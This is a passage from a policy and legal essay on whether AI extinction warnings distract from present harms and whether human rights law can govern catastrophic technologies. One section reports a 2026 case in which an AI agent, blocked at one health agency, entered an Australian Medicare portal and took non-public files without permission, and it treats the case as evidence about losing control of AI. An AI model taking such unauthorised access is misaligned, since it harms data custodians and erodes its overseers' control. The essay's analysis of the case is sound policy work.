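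The second warning, issued on 30 May, was a single sentence. Its signatories called for the world to prioritize reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, alongside other large risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 350 people signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement proposed no measures and did not mention present harms, and some of its signatories ran the companies building the technology. *Nature* soon published an editorial urging readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a published reply.

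### What the charge claims

To say that these warnings distract from present harms is to claim that people would be doing more about those harms if nobody had talked of extinction. The public might worry less about biased software, funders might spend less on fighting it, or legislators might neglect it while they write rules for machines that do not exist. The claim may be true of one group and false of another. Voters may care as much as ever about a welfare office's faulty AI while the parliamentary committee that could investigate it devotes the year to superintelligence. Cremer and Kemp's worry about the influence of a small group of researchers mostly concerns funders and legislators.

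*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses press articles to reconstruct the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. According to this argument, such talk distracts because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future systems.

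Swoboda and colleagues doubt every step of this argument. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the fear and the investment in generative AI, which grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have dominated policy by playing dangers down, so their prominence does not depend on talk of extinction. And in 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees warning regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted the public to be afraid.

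The point about investment is convincing. The others are weaker, because executives who would have been powerful anyway may still gain from presenting themselves as the people who understand the danger. A company can also welcome vague warnings about the future while suppressing specific ones about its own products. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, engineers who remove biased material from training data may do little to prevent extinction. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

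### AlgorithmWatch's objection

In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decision-making, made a more philosophical version of the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI carries long-term risks and that work on present and future harms could in theory go together. They think this fails in practice because longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, and the result outweighs any present concern. This calculation has no obvious place for a person's dignity, and her rights, which should limit what others may do to her, become quantities that can be outweighed.

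This is a sound objection to ranking every harm by its expected effect on all future generations. It applies to Bostrom's calculation, in which a tiny reduction in risk is worth a hundred million lives. But people can worry about extinction without ranking harms like this. The 2023 statement listed AI alongside other dangers rather than above them. Someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive, and who would never trade away a basic right, can still think that a 1 per cent chance that they all die (80 million expected deaths) deserves a great deal of work.

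Loi and colleagues also describe how human rights violations could increase existential risk: the violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and governments then cannot deal with a danger to everyone. They consider this pathway about as plausible as a takeover by AI. They suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, but admit that this suspicion needs empirical research. If they are right about the pathway, protecting rights also reduces existential risk, which gives longtermists a reason of their own to care about present harms.

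### Money and legislation

The position paper's main evidence on funding is that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The foundation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good with limited money. Its grants diverted funding from present harms from AI only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on those harms. But Open Philanthropy also funds work on malaria and farm animals, and the money might otherwise have gone to those causes.

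Funders who already cared about present harms kept giving. In 2021, for example, the Ford Foundation granted $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The foundation may have begun planning that grant before the statement appeared, and it might have given even more if there had been no warnings of extinction.

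Loi and colleagues cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship as evidence of influence on legislation. The fellowship placed a policy specialist with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that the foundation had access to an important office, but it does not show what the specialist changed or whether present harms received less attention as a result.

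Swoboda and colleagues point to laws that dealt with present harms despite the warnings of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump later revoked, covered bias, fraud and job losses. In Britain, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The EU AI Act covers both kinds of harm, though the EU later postponed the Act's rights assessment and left the duties on the most capable models in force.

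These examples don't show how much legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, but they suggest that the two causes face a common obstacle. Newsom justified his veto partly by the burden on California's AI companies, and a legislator who accepts that reason may also reject a strict law against biased hiring software.

The article on the Global Digital Compact argues that neither fears of human extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the situation of poorer countries well. Kenya, for instance, had organised misinformation before language models existed. People who campaign against present harms also have to choose whose harms to count.

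### Does reading about extinction reduce concern?

The claim that these warnings distract the public is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

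Participants then rated harms on up to three measures: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| AI could cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
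| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is, a drop of 0.42, and it could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. In the larger third study, the rating rose slightly instead, by an amount that chance could easily explain. That result makes a true drop of more than about a fifth of a point unlikely, at least among Americans.

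Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated every harm instead of one chosen at random, so it was not an exact repeat. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

Participants also read only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of news, and answered soon afterward. Hoes is suitably modest in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because the distraction claim also covers money and law.

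### Which warnings make people act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages about AI would lead people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, and they want a public movement strong enough to win rules against catastrophic risk too. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

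Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages chosen at random. People saw each message about three times on average. They had to pick the most and the least compelling of the four, so they could not call everything important. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. According to the abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

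The survey measured which messages people found compelling, but not whether anyone later signed a petition. In separate focus groups, people worried about losing their jobs but rarely saw this as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey tested only three messages per theme, a small sample of what a campaign could say, and one badly received message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, pulled down the average for mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people do sometimes find warnings of large-scale death compelling.

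Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. They acknowledge they have not tested this explanation on AI. They advise starting with harms people recognise and then pressing for safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against larger dangers. They warn that a campaign over chatbots and suicide, for example, might win only an age limit.

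Their results are consistent with those of Hoes and Gilardi, because the two studies asked different questions. For example, a man might rate his concern about job losses at 8 out of 10 and his concern about extinction at 3. If he reads a warning and his concern about extinction rises to 4 while his concern about jobs stays at 8, the warning has not distracted him. If he then has to choose between a petition about jobs and one about extinction, he still picks jobs. Warnings that persuade few people to act are also unlikely to draw much attention away from other problems.

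The message test suggests that if a campaign had $1 million to spend on advertising, messages about extinction might lead fewer people to contact their representatives than messages about children would. This problem is different from distraction, because nobody's concern for children would fall.

Neither study tested legislators or funders, and the findings cannot be assumed to apply to them because their choices are more constrained. A person can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, but a foundation cannot give the same $10 million to two causes, and a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend it on biased hiring. A few officials may also change their minds in private meetings that have little to do with public opinion. A better test would compare the grants, hearings and bills of similar institutions that heard the warnings at different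 times. Even then, researchers would have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which was released only months earlier.

### An AI agent in the Medicare files

In 2026 Australia discovered a breach that both sides of the dispute could use as evidence. OpenAI had asked an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government released on 23 November to trace what followed.

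OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

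OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised on 6 October before the Australian parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He agreed that the Medicare portal breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI said its agents had not opened any personal health records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

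The two approaches explain different things about these facts. Applying them here is an interpretation, not a finding of the committee.

A human rights lawyer would first ask who was wronged. On present evidence, no patient has a strong privacy claim, because general Medicare statistics do not reveal anyone's illnesses. The government was responsible for the files, but in human rights law a state mainly has duties rather than claims of its own. The government owed patients reasonable protection for their data, and it learned that its portal was insecure only because a foreign company wrote to it. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government later ordered departments to urgently review outdated computer systems.

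If the agent had opened one woman's record of HIV treatment, her claim would be much clearer. The government would owe her an explanation and an effective remedy, and OpenAI would have a responsibility to help put things right. The delay in telling her would be part of the wrong, because she could not have complained or protected herself without knowing about the breach. On 18 September the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publicise the breach unless both sides consented. Such an agreement could have kept her from finding out for even longer.

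For someone worried about losing control of AI, it matters much less whether the files named any patients. An agent with an ordinary task met a barrier, looked for the data elsewhere and took it without permission. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice. The breach is therefore evidence that AI systems use means nobody approved and that the people responsible for them fail to see it, which are two early steps towards losing control. This was not an isolated fault, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents.

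The breach is much weaker evidence for the later steps. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access, and Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". Nobody was trying to stop the agent, whereas a system that took control from humanity would have to keep going while people tried to stop it.

A rough calculation shows how far such an event should change someone's mind. Take a woman who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people will permanently lose control of AI. She thinks a breach like this had a 90 per cent chance of happening if that is where things are heading, and a 60 per cent chance even if developers eventually solve the problem. Her new estimate should be:

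(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63, or about 14 per cent.

The inputs are invented, but a modest rise makes sense because badly behaved early agents are likely in both futures, so they are only weak evidence of which one she is in.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. It published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation was to consider requiring AI incidents to be reported within a fixed time. Accepting it does not yet create a duty to report, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government also plans an AI safety regulator and will consider a new crime of failing to prevent a model from causing harm.

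OpenAI will probably go unpunished. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, though the police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Prompt reporting would help under either approach, since patients cannot seek a remedy for a secret breach and safety researchers cannot learn from one. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* lists six obligations that the Australian government is considering for AI companies, including safety controls, independent evaluation and prompt notice to the government. A human rights lawyer would also want companies to tell the people affected, which none of the six requires. Someone worried about loss of control would also want reports of agents that misbehaved in a company's own tests without accessing anyone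 else's computers.

The case also counts against the claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Services Australia rated the breach "low" in impact, and a human hacker who opened the same statistics would probably not have prompted plans for a national AI regulator. Fear of what AI agents might do next seems to have drawn attention to the existing problems of poor security and slow disclosure, though it may not have helped people wrongly refused loans by more ordinary programs.

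### When the companies ask to slow down

In 2023, critics could say that executives who signed warnings about AI were advertising its power while racing to build it. That became harder to say in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. OpenAI postponed a new model over safety concerns days after Australia disclosed the breaches, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

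A company that delays a product gives up sales, at least for a while. Information Age reports that OpenAI also said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching for other incidents involving its agents. These costs are evidence against the view that the warnings are only marketing. They also weaken Loi and colleagues' claim that existential risk is convenient for companies because it does not threaten their near-term profits.

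The companies may still be trying to regulate themselves. A voluntary slowdown lets a few executives decide how much danger is acceptable and when to speed up again, and an agreement between market leaders could also protect them from smaller rivals. OpenAI had strong reasons to look cautious after its agents broke into government websites. Kwon told the Australian committee that the company would welcome compulsory reporting, but this is a fairly small concession. If OpenAI supported the proposal to make failing to prevent harm a crime, that would be better evidence that it accepts outside control.

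Slowing AI development also does not by itself help people whom existing systems already harm. If new models were paused, the twenty landlords could keep using the same scoring program, and the woman they rejected would still have nowhere to live. Amodei's outside evaluators could do more for someone like her if they also tested models for discrimination, in addition to attempts to evade control.

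## Whether the right to life covers catastrophic technology

People who warn of human extinction rarely appeal to human rights law. The German legal scholar Silja Voeneky sees this as a gap. In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), she argues that binding human rights can help govern such risks from science and technology.

Her argument covers only human-made risks that could kill most or all people on Earth. An asteroid does not count, because nobody is responsible for it. Her examples, listed in Voeneky and Neuman's *Human Rights, Democracy, and Legitimacy in a World of Disorder*, are experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, gene drives (which spread an altered gene through a wild population), climate engineering and AI.

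In Voeneky's interpretation, states already have a legal duty to assess these risks and reduce them, in proportion to the probability and severity of a disaster. She bases this duty on the right to life, which supports restrictions on dangerous experiments, and on freedom of science, which protects researchers from bans based on far-fetched fears. Voeneky thinks this would help answer scientists who claim that "human society is incapable of defining what it wants". More than 170 countries have already agreed to protect the right to life by joining the main treaty that covers it.

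Probability and severity are also the two parts of expected harm. If Voeneky is right, states have a human rights duty to do much of what existential risk researchers ask. But no treaty contains her formula, and courts and UN bodies have gone only part of the way towards it.

### Foreseeable threats to life

The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors it. The committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, explains how it interprets the right to life. This interpretation carries weight with courts but does not bind governments.

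According to the Committee, states must protect life from all "reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies. A state may violate the right even if nobody dies. A state that licensed a smallpox laboratory and never inspected it could therefore be in breach before any virus escaped. States must exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable care, but they need not guarantee safety or take measures that would burden them disproportionately. The Committee also wants governments to plan for disasters such as radioactive accidents and cyberattacks that disrupt essential services.

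The Committee is stricter about weapons. In the 1980s it described nuclear weapons as among the greatest threats to the right to life, so the idea that this right covers catastrophic technology is not new. In 2018 it added that using or threatening to use weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with respect for the right to life. States must not develop them, must keep them away from terrorists and other private groups, and must guard against accidental use. An AI model that gave reliable instructions for making smallpox deadlier would arguably fall under the duty to keep such weapons from private groups. But the Committee qualified all these duties with the words "in accordance with their international obligations", which lets a nuclear power argue that it has no duties beyond those in the treaties it has joined.

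The Committee put the burden of proof on the state for autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment. It said that nobody should develop such a weapon and put it into operation unless it has been established that its use conforms with the right to life and other international law. The Committee did not extend this rule to AI systems that might escape human control. If it did, a developer would have to show that a system was safe before using it, without critics first having to show that it was dangerous.

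### A real and immediate risk

The European Court of Human Rights has developed much of the case law on positive obligations. Its best-known test comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy's father dead, and the family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The Court held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person and failed to take reasonable steps that might have prevented the death. The family lost because the Court did not think the police should have known that lives were in such danger.

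In later cases the Court applied the duty to dangers that were not aimed at a particular person. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the shacks beside it. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier, but the authorities did not act on the warning. The Court ruled in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life. The ruling is a helpful precedent for anyone worried about a laboratory whose dangers experts have already reported to the authorities.

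The *Osman* test still differs from Voeneky's formula. Measured by expected deaths, a laboratory with a tiny chance of killing everyone on Earth can be far worse than one with a much larger chance of killing only its neighbours. But a judge applying the test considers the danger to the people bringing the case. That danger might be 1 in 100 for a neighbour of the second laboratory and only 1 in 1,000,000 for anyone threatened by the first. The Court has never set a numerical threshold, but the neighbour clearly has the stronger claim.

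### Three environmental rulings

No international court has ruled that a state must prevent a technology from causing human extinction. The nearest precedents concern pollution and climate change, which also endanger very large numbers of people through the actions of many companies and governments.

In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women and four individual women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their government was doing too little about climate change. The Court found a violation of the right to private and family life, as Greenpeace Switzerland's *Victory for Swiss Senior Women for Climate Protection* reports, but did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life. It rejected the four individual complaints because the women did not qualify as victims. To count as a victim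 of climate change, a person must be intensely exposed to its effects and have a pressing need for individual protection. The Court called this threshold especially high, and set it there because it did not want to let anyone sue on behalf of the general public.

The association could sue, however, because it existed to defend people against climate change and genuinely represented its more than 2,500 members, all aged 64 or over. Hösli and Rehmann (2024), in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, explain that Switzerland must now review and amend its climate policies. The Court let the Swiss government choose the measures, under the supervision of other European governments.

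The second case, *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), concerned the countryside around Naples, where criminal groups had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. About 2.9 million people live in the area, and the authorities had recorded polluted groundwater and higher rates of cancer, according to the Court's press release, *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025). The judges unanimously found that Italy had violated the right to life. They gave it two years from 30 April 2025 to adopt a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform.

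The residents did not have to prove that the waste had made them ill. The Court found a "sufficiently serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent risk" to life, and held that uncertainty about the precise effects on any one person's health did not remove the duty to protect them. Heri (2025) describes this as a risk-based approach to causation. Without this approach, a government could escape responsibility for widespread pollution because nobody could trace a particular tumour to a particular dump.

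As ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) explains, the Court granted standing to individuals who lived in municipalities officially listed as affected, but denied it to the associations and to applicants who lived elsewhere. This reversed the outcome of the Swiss case, where the association had standing and the individuals did not. The special rule for associations therefore seems, for now, to apply only to climate change cases.

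The third ruling is the advisory opinion on climate change that the International Court of Justice delivered on 23 July 2025. Such opinions do not bind states, but they influence other courts. The judges said that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. They also said that people cannot fully enjoy their human rights unless states protect the climate. A state that breaches its duties may have to compensate the countries it harmed, if those countries can show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the harm. The judges could rely on scientific reports that governments had approved, but nothing comparable exists for the claim that AI could end humanity.

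### A claim over mirror bacteria or AI

Suppose the Portuguese government licenses a company in Lisbon to create mirror bacteria, while an American company trains an AI system that some experts think could escape human control. A woman who lives beside the Lisbon laboratory goes to court over both. Her claim about the bacteria has some chance of succeeding. Her claim about the AI system would probably fail at the first step, standing, and would face serious difficulties at most of the later ones.

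**Standing.** The woman lives near the laboratory, so her position resembles that of the Italians who lived in the listed municipalities. If a worker carried the bacteria home, people in her street would probably be among the first in danger. The AI system threatens her no more than it threatens anyone else, so she could hardly show the intense personal exposure that the four Swiss women lacked. An association might try to sue on her behalf, but the Court refused to hear associations in the Italian case. Standing becomes harder to establish as a technology's danger spreads more widely, because no applicant is more exposed than anyone else.

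Some scholars question this preference for people whom a court can identify. In a chapter that Voeneky and Neuman summarise, I. Glenn Cohen gives reasons against building into the right to health a preference for identified lives over "statistical" ones, meaning the lives of people who will certainly be harmed but whom nobody can yet name. He accepts that there are arguments for the preference, including that we know more about the claims of identified people. His reasoning would help the woman's case if judges applied it to the right to life.

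Portugal could not claim ignorance of the risk from mirror bacteria, because 38 scientists warned about it in *Science* and a German government committee supported their main findings. That should meet the Human Rights Committee's test of a reasonably foreseeable threat. The European test is harder to meet, because the risk must also be imminent and nobody has yet made a mirror cell. Around Naples, by contrast, the waste was already in the ground, and scientists were unsure only about how it would affect each resident.

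Much depends on what "immediate" means. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions, partly on the basis of the right to life. It held that an immediate risk is one that directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm may come decades later. If the Portuguese courts took the same view, the woman could argue that the licence threatened her directly because it allowed the company to make the bacteria as soon as it was able to. If they required danger in the near future, her claim would probably fail on this point.

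The AI claim has a more basic problem, since experts dispute whether the danger exists at all. Earlier cases suggest how judges would respond. In the 1990s two residents of Tahiti complained to the Human Rights Committee about French nuclear tests, which they feared would fracture an atoll and release radioactive material. The Committee rejected the complaint, observing that the claim was highly controversial among scientists and that the Committee could not determine who was right.

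A German citizen feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth, and went to court to make Germany act against the experiments. The German Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear the complaint in 2010. It held that a complainant must explain coherently how a feared harm could come about, even if that harm is the destruction of the Earth. This seems right, because otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a large enough disaster. A good threat model therefore helps a great deal in court. The judges found no coherent pathway to harm in the collider complaint, whereas the warning about mirror bacteria describes one that other scientists have checked.

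**Causation** is easier to prove than it looks. In the Swiss case, the Court asked whether reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, so the woman would not have to prove that government action would certainly have prevented the disaster. Refusing the laboratory a licence would clearly meet this test. Portugal has less power over an American AI system, but the Court did not accept Switzerland's small share of the world's emissions as an excuse. The woman could ask for defences within Portugal's control, such as staff who can run the water supply by hand.

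Jurisdiction limits which states must answer for a dangerous technology, and to whom. Portugal must answer for a laboratory in Lisbon. The United States is outside the European Court's reach and has never accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. On the day of the Swiss ruling, the European Court also rejected a climate change case that six young Portuguese people had brought against 33 countries, including Portugal. It refused to extend the other countries' obligations to people living in Portugal.

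The Human Rights Committee takes the wider view that states must ensure that companies based on their territory do not endanger the lives of people abroad in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" way. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that this arguably goes beyond the usual test of whether a state has power or effective control over the person. On the Committee's view, the United States may owe the woman a duty to regulate its AI companies, but she has no international body to complain to if it breaches that duty.

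If the woman won her case over the laboratory, a Portuguese court could cancel the licence. A remedy at the European level would take much longer. The Italian applicants began their case in 2014, won in 2025, and may have to wait until 2027 for the measures the Court ordered. This delay is terrible for people who live beside burning waste, but they will still get some of the benefit. An order to contain mirror bacteria would be of little use if it arrived after they had spread through the soil. The Council of Europe's AI convention would not solve this problem, since it has no court of its own.

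### Rights for future generations

Two proposals would change the law to address some of these obstacles. A group of human rights experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations in February 2023. They argue that human rights law is not limited to people now alive, and that states must respect, protect and fulfil the rights of those who come later. They also want future generations to have representatives to defend their interests. The principles do not bind any government, and philosophers disagree about whether people who do not yet exist can hold rights.

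Representatives could help with standing, since a commissioner for future generations could challenge the Lisbon licence without living nearby. Harm eighty years away would also no longer seem too remote to matter. The principles work less well against extinction, because they define future generations as those who will exist and inherit the Earth. Our great-grandchildren would have a complaint under the principles if mirror bacteria left them a barren world, but if the bacteria killed everyone next year, the only people wronged would be those alive now, because no great-grandchildren would ever exist.

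### A crime of endangering humanity

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes a new international crime, postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". The law would protect both present and future people, and would punish such conduct whether or not a disaster followed.

She compares postericide to drunk driving. A prosecutor does not have to show that a particular drunk driver was about to hit someone, because driving drunk is the kind of act that kills people. Similarly, a prosecutor in a postericide case would have to show that the accused did the kind of thing that creates or worsens an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued. The accused must also have intended to create the danger or consciously disregarded it. Companies or governments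 would usually be behind such conduct, but the court would try the individuals responsible.

McKinnon builds her case on near extinction so that the crime has victims. People living through a collapse would lose their safety, food and medical care, and any confidence of having them tomorrow. She calls this a loss of human security, and doubts that an individual right to security can explain what is wrong with it. Suppose most people freely decided not to have children, so that humanity dwindled away. If everyone had a right to the security that a continuing society provides, the childless would be violating it, and would seem to have a duty to reproduce. McKinnon finds this unacceptable, and prefers to treat security as a public good that people need to enjoy their rights.

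The new crime would avoid the problem of standing, because a prosecutor acts for the public and need not be a victim. It would not avoid the problem of disputed probabilities. McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks that precise probabilities stop mattering when three conditions hold:

- the possible loss is massive
- people understand well how it would happen, and the conditions for it are accumulating
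- preventing it would not cost too much

Climate change meets the second condition fairly well, and both of McKinnon's detailed examples concern the climate, including one in which an American president wrecks the Paris Agreement and the world warms by 7°C. She accepts that the evidence is much thinner for AI and synthetic biology. A scientist who released mirror bacteria would be a plausible defendant, since biologists can explain step by step how the bacteria might spread. The head of an AI company could reply that nobody understands how a system like his would take control. He would find it harder to deny knowing of the danger if he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

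That possibility also gives executives a reason to stop talking about the risk. McKinnon worries that her proposed law might lead people to hide dangerous conduct, making it harder to stop. She also concedes that international criminal law is fragile and that such an ambitious new crime might weaken it further. International criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the International Criminal Court, so many of the most likely defendants would be outside its jurisdiction unless they acted in a member country.

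*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a rival crime, "omnicide", that would cover only the intentional destruction of humanity. Governments might accept this more readily, but it would miss almost every accidental catastrophe caused by a company or laboratory. Postericide would share a weakness with the proposed crime of ecocide, or severe environmental destruction. In the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question*, one contributor argues that adding a crime without wider reform would not reach the companies mainly responsible or provide reparation to all the victims.

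### Are judges suited to this?

The strongest practical objection is that courts might stop harmless or valuable projects. In a forum discussion of *Would it make sense to use human rights law against catastrophic risks* (Ramiro, 2022), one commenter imagined a 2029 news report about a residents' group opposing a British chip factory. In the report, a judge agrees that planners failed to consider the existential risk from the AI its chips might make possible, and the factory is delayed by at least five years. Another commenter feared that if everything became a human rights issue, people would find it harder to focus on the most important ones. Voeneky and Neuman similarly warn against broadening human rights until they become "blurred, unrecognizable, and inoperable".

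Ramiro replied that judges might rule against research whose dangers they could understand, especially if something similar had already caused harm, but were unlikely to block technology in general. The collider and nuclear test cases support him, since the judges were extremely cautious. But his reply offers little reassurance to someone worried about extinction, because if courts wait for an example of harm, they will not protect people from the first escaped virus.

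Judges can often decide such cases without estimating the risk themselves. In the Italian case, they examined what the authorities had done with the information they had, and found no systematic or coordinated response. They did not calculate how many residents would get cancer. A court could similarly ask whether the ministry responsible for the Lisbon laboratory commissioned an independent assessment, whether it considered safer research with mirror molecules, and whether anyone inspected the building. The answers do not depend on whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

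This works well when a government has been careless, but badly when it has studied a danger properly and decided to accept it, because a judge who overruled that decision would have to weigh the disputed probabilities after all. Whether to ban a whole line of AI research is such a decision, and a parliament is better placed to make it because voters can remove its members if they get it wrong. But a parliament can also ignore a danger for years, as Italian politicians did with the waste around Naples, and people who live with the danger then need a court to turn to.

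## How rights differ from existential needs

Courts enforce rights, but a person who merely needs something may have no legal claim to it. George Church mentioned human rights and "our existential needs" together without explaining how they are related. Existential needs concern survival alone, but some philosophers think human rights rest on broader needs, which would explain why the two ideas are easy to confuse.

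### How a need becomes a right

In *Human Rights, Basic Needs, and Scarcity*, the political philosopher David Miller (2007) defines needs as the things a person must have to avoid harm. Harms include pain, early death and being unable to live a minimally decent life. In a decent life, a person can work, play, learn and raise a family without having to give up one of these for another. Basic needs are the conditions for such a life in any society, and Miller grounds human rights in them. They include food, health care, and freedom of movement and expression. Other needs depend on the society a person lives in. Everyone needs shelter, for example, but only people in settled societies need a fixed home. Miller thinks a need like this gives a person rights against her fellow citizens, not against humanity at large.

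Even a basic need does not always create a matching right. A woman with an incurable cancer needs a treatment that does not exist, so nobody can have a duty to give it to her. A man with failing kidneys needs a transplant, but he has no right to a kidney from someone who refuses to donate one. Miller concludes that there is "no direct path" from needs to rights, because a right also places burdens on other people. The need may still support a different right. For example, the cancer patient may be able to claim that her government should spend some of its medical research budget looking for a cure.

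Henry Shue, whose test for uncertain dangers Catriona McKinnon borrowed, started from rights instead. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he argued that some rights are basic because nobody can enjoy any other right without them. A woman has no real freedom to vote if thugs can beat her at the polling station or if she is too hungry to walk there. Shue therefore counted physical security and subsistence as basic, along with some liberties. He thought society had to guarantee them against predictable threats it could do something about.

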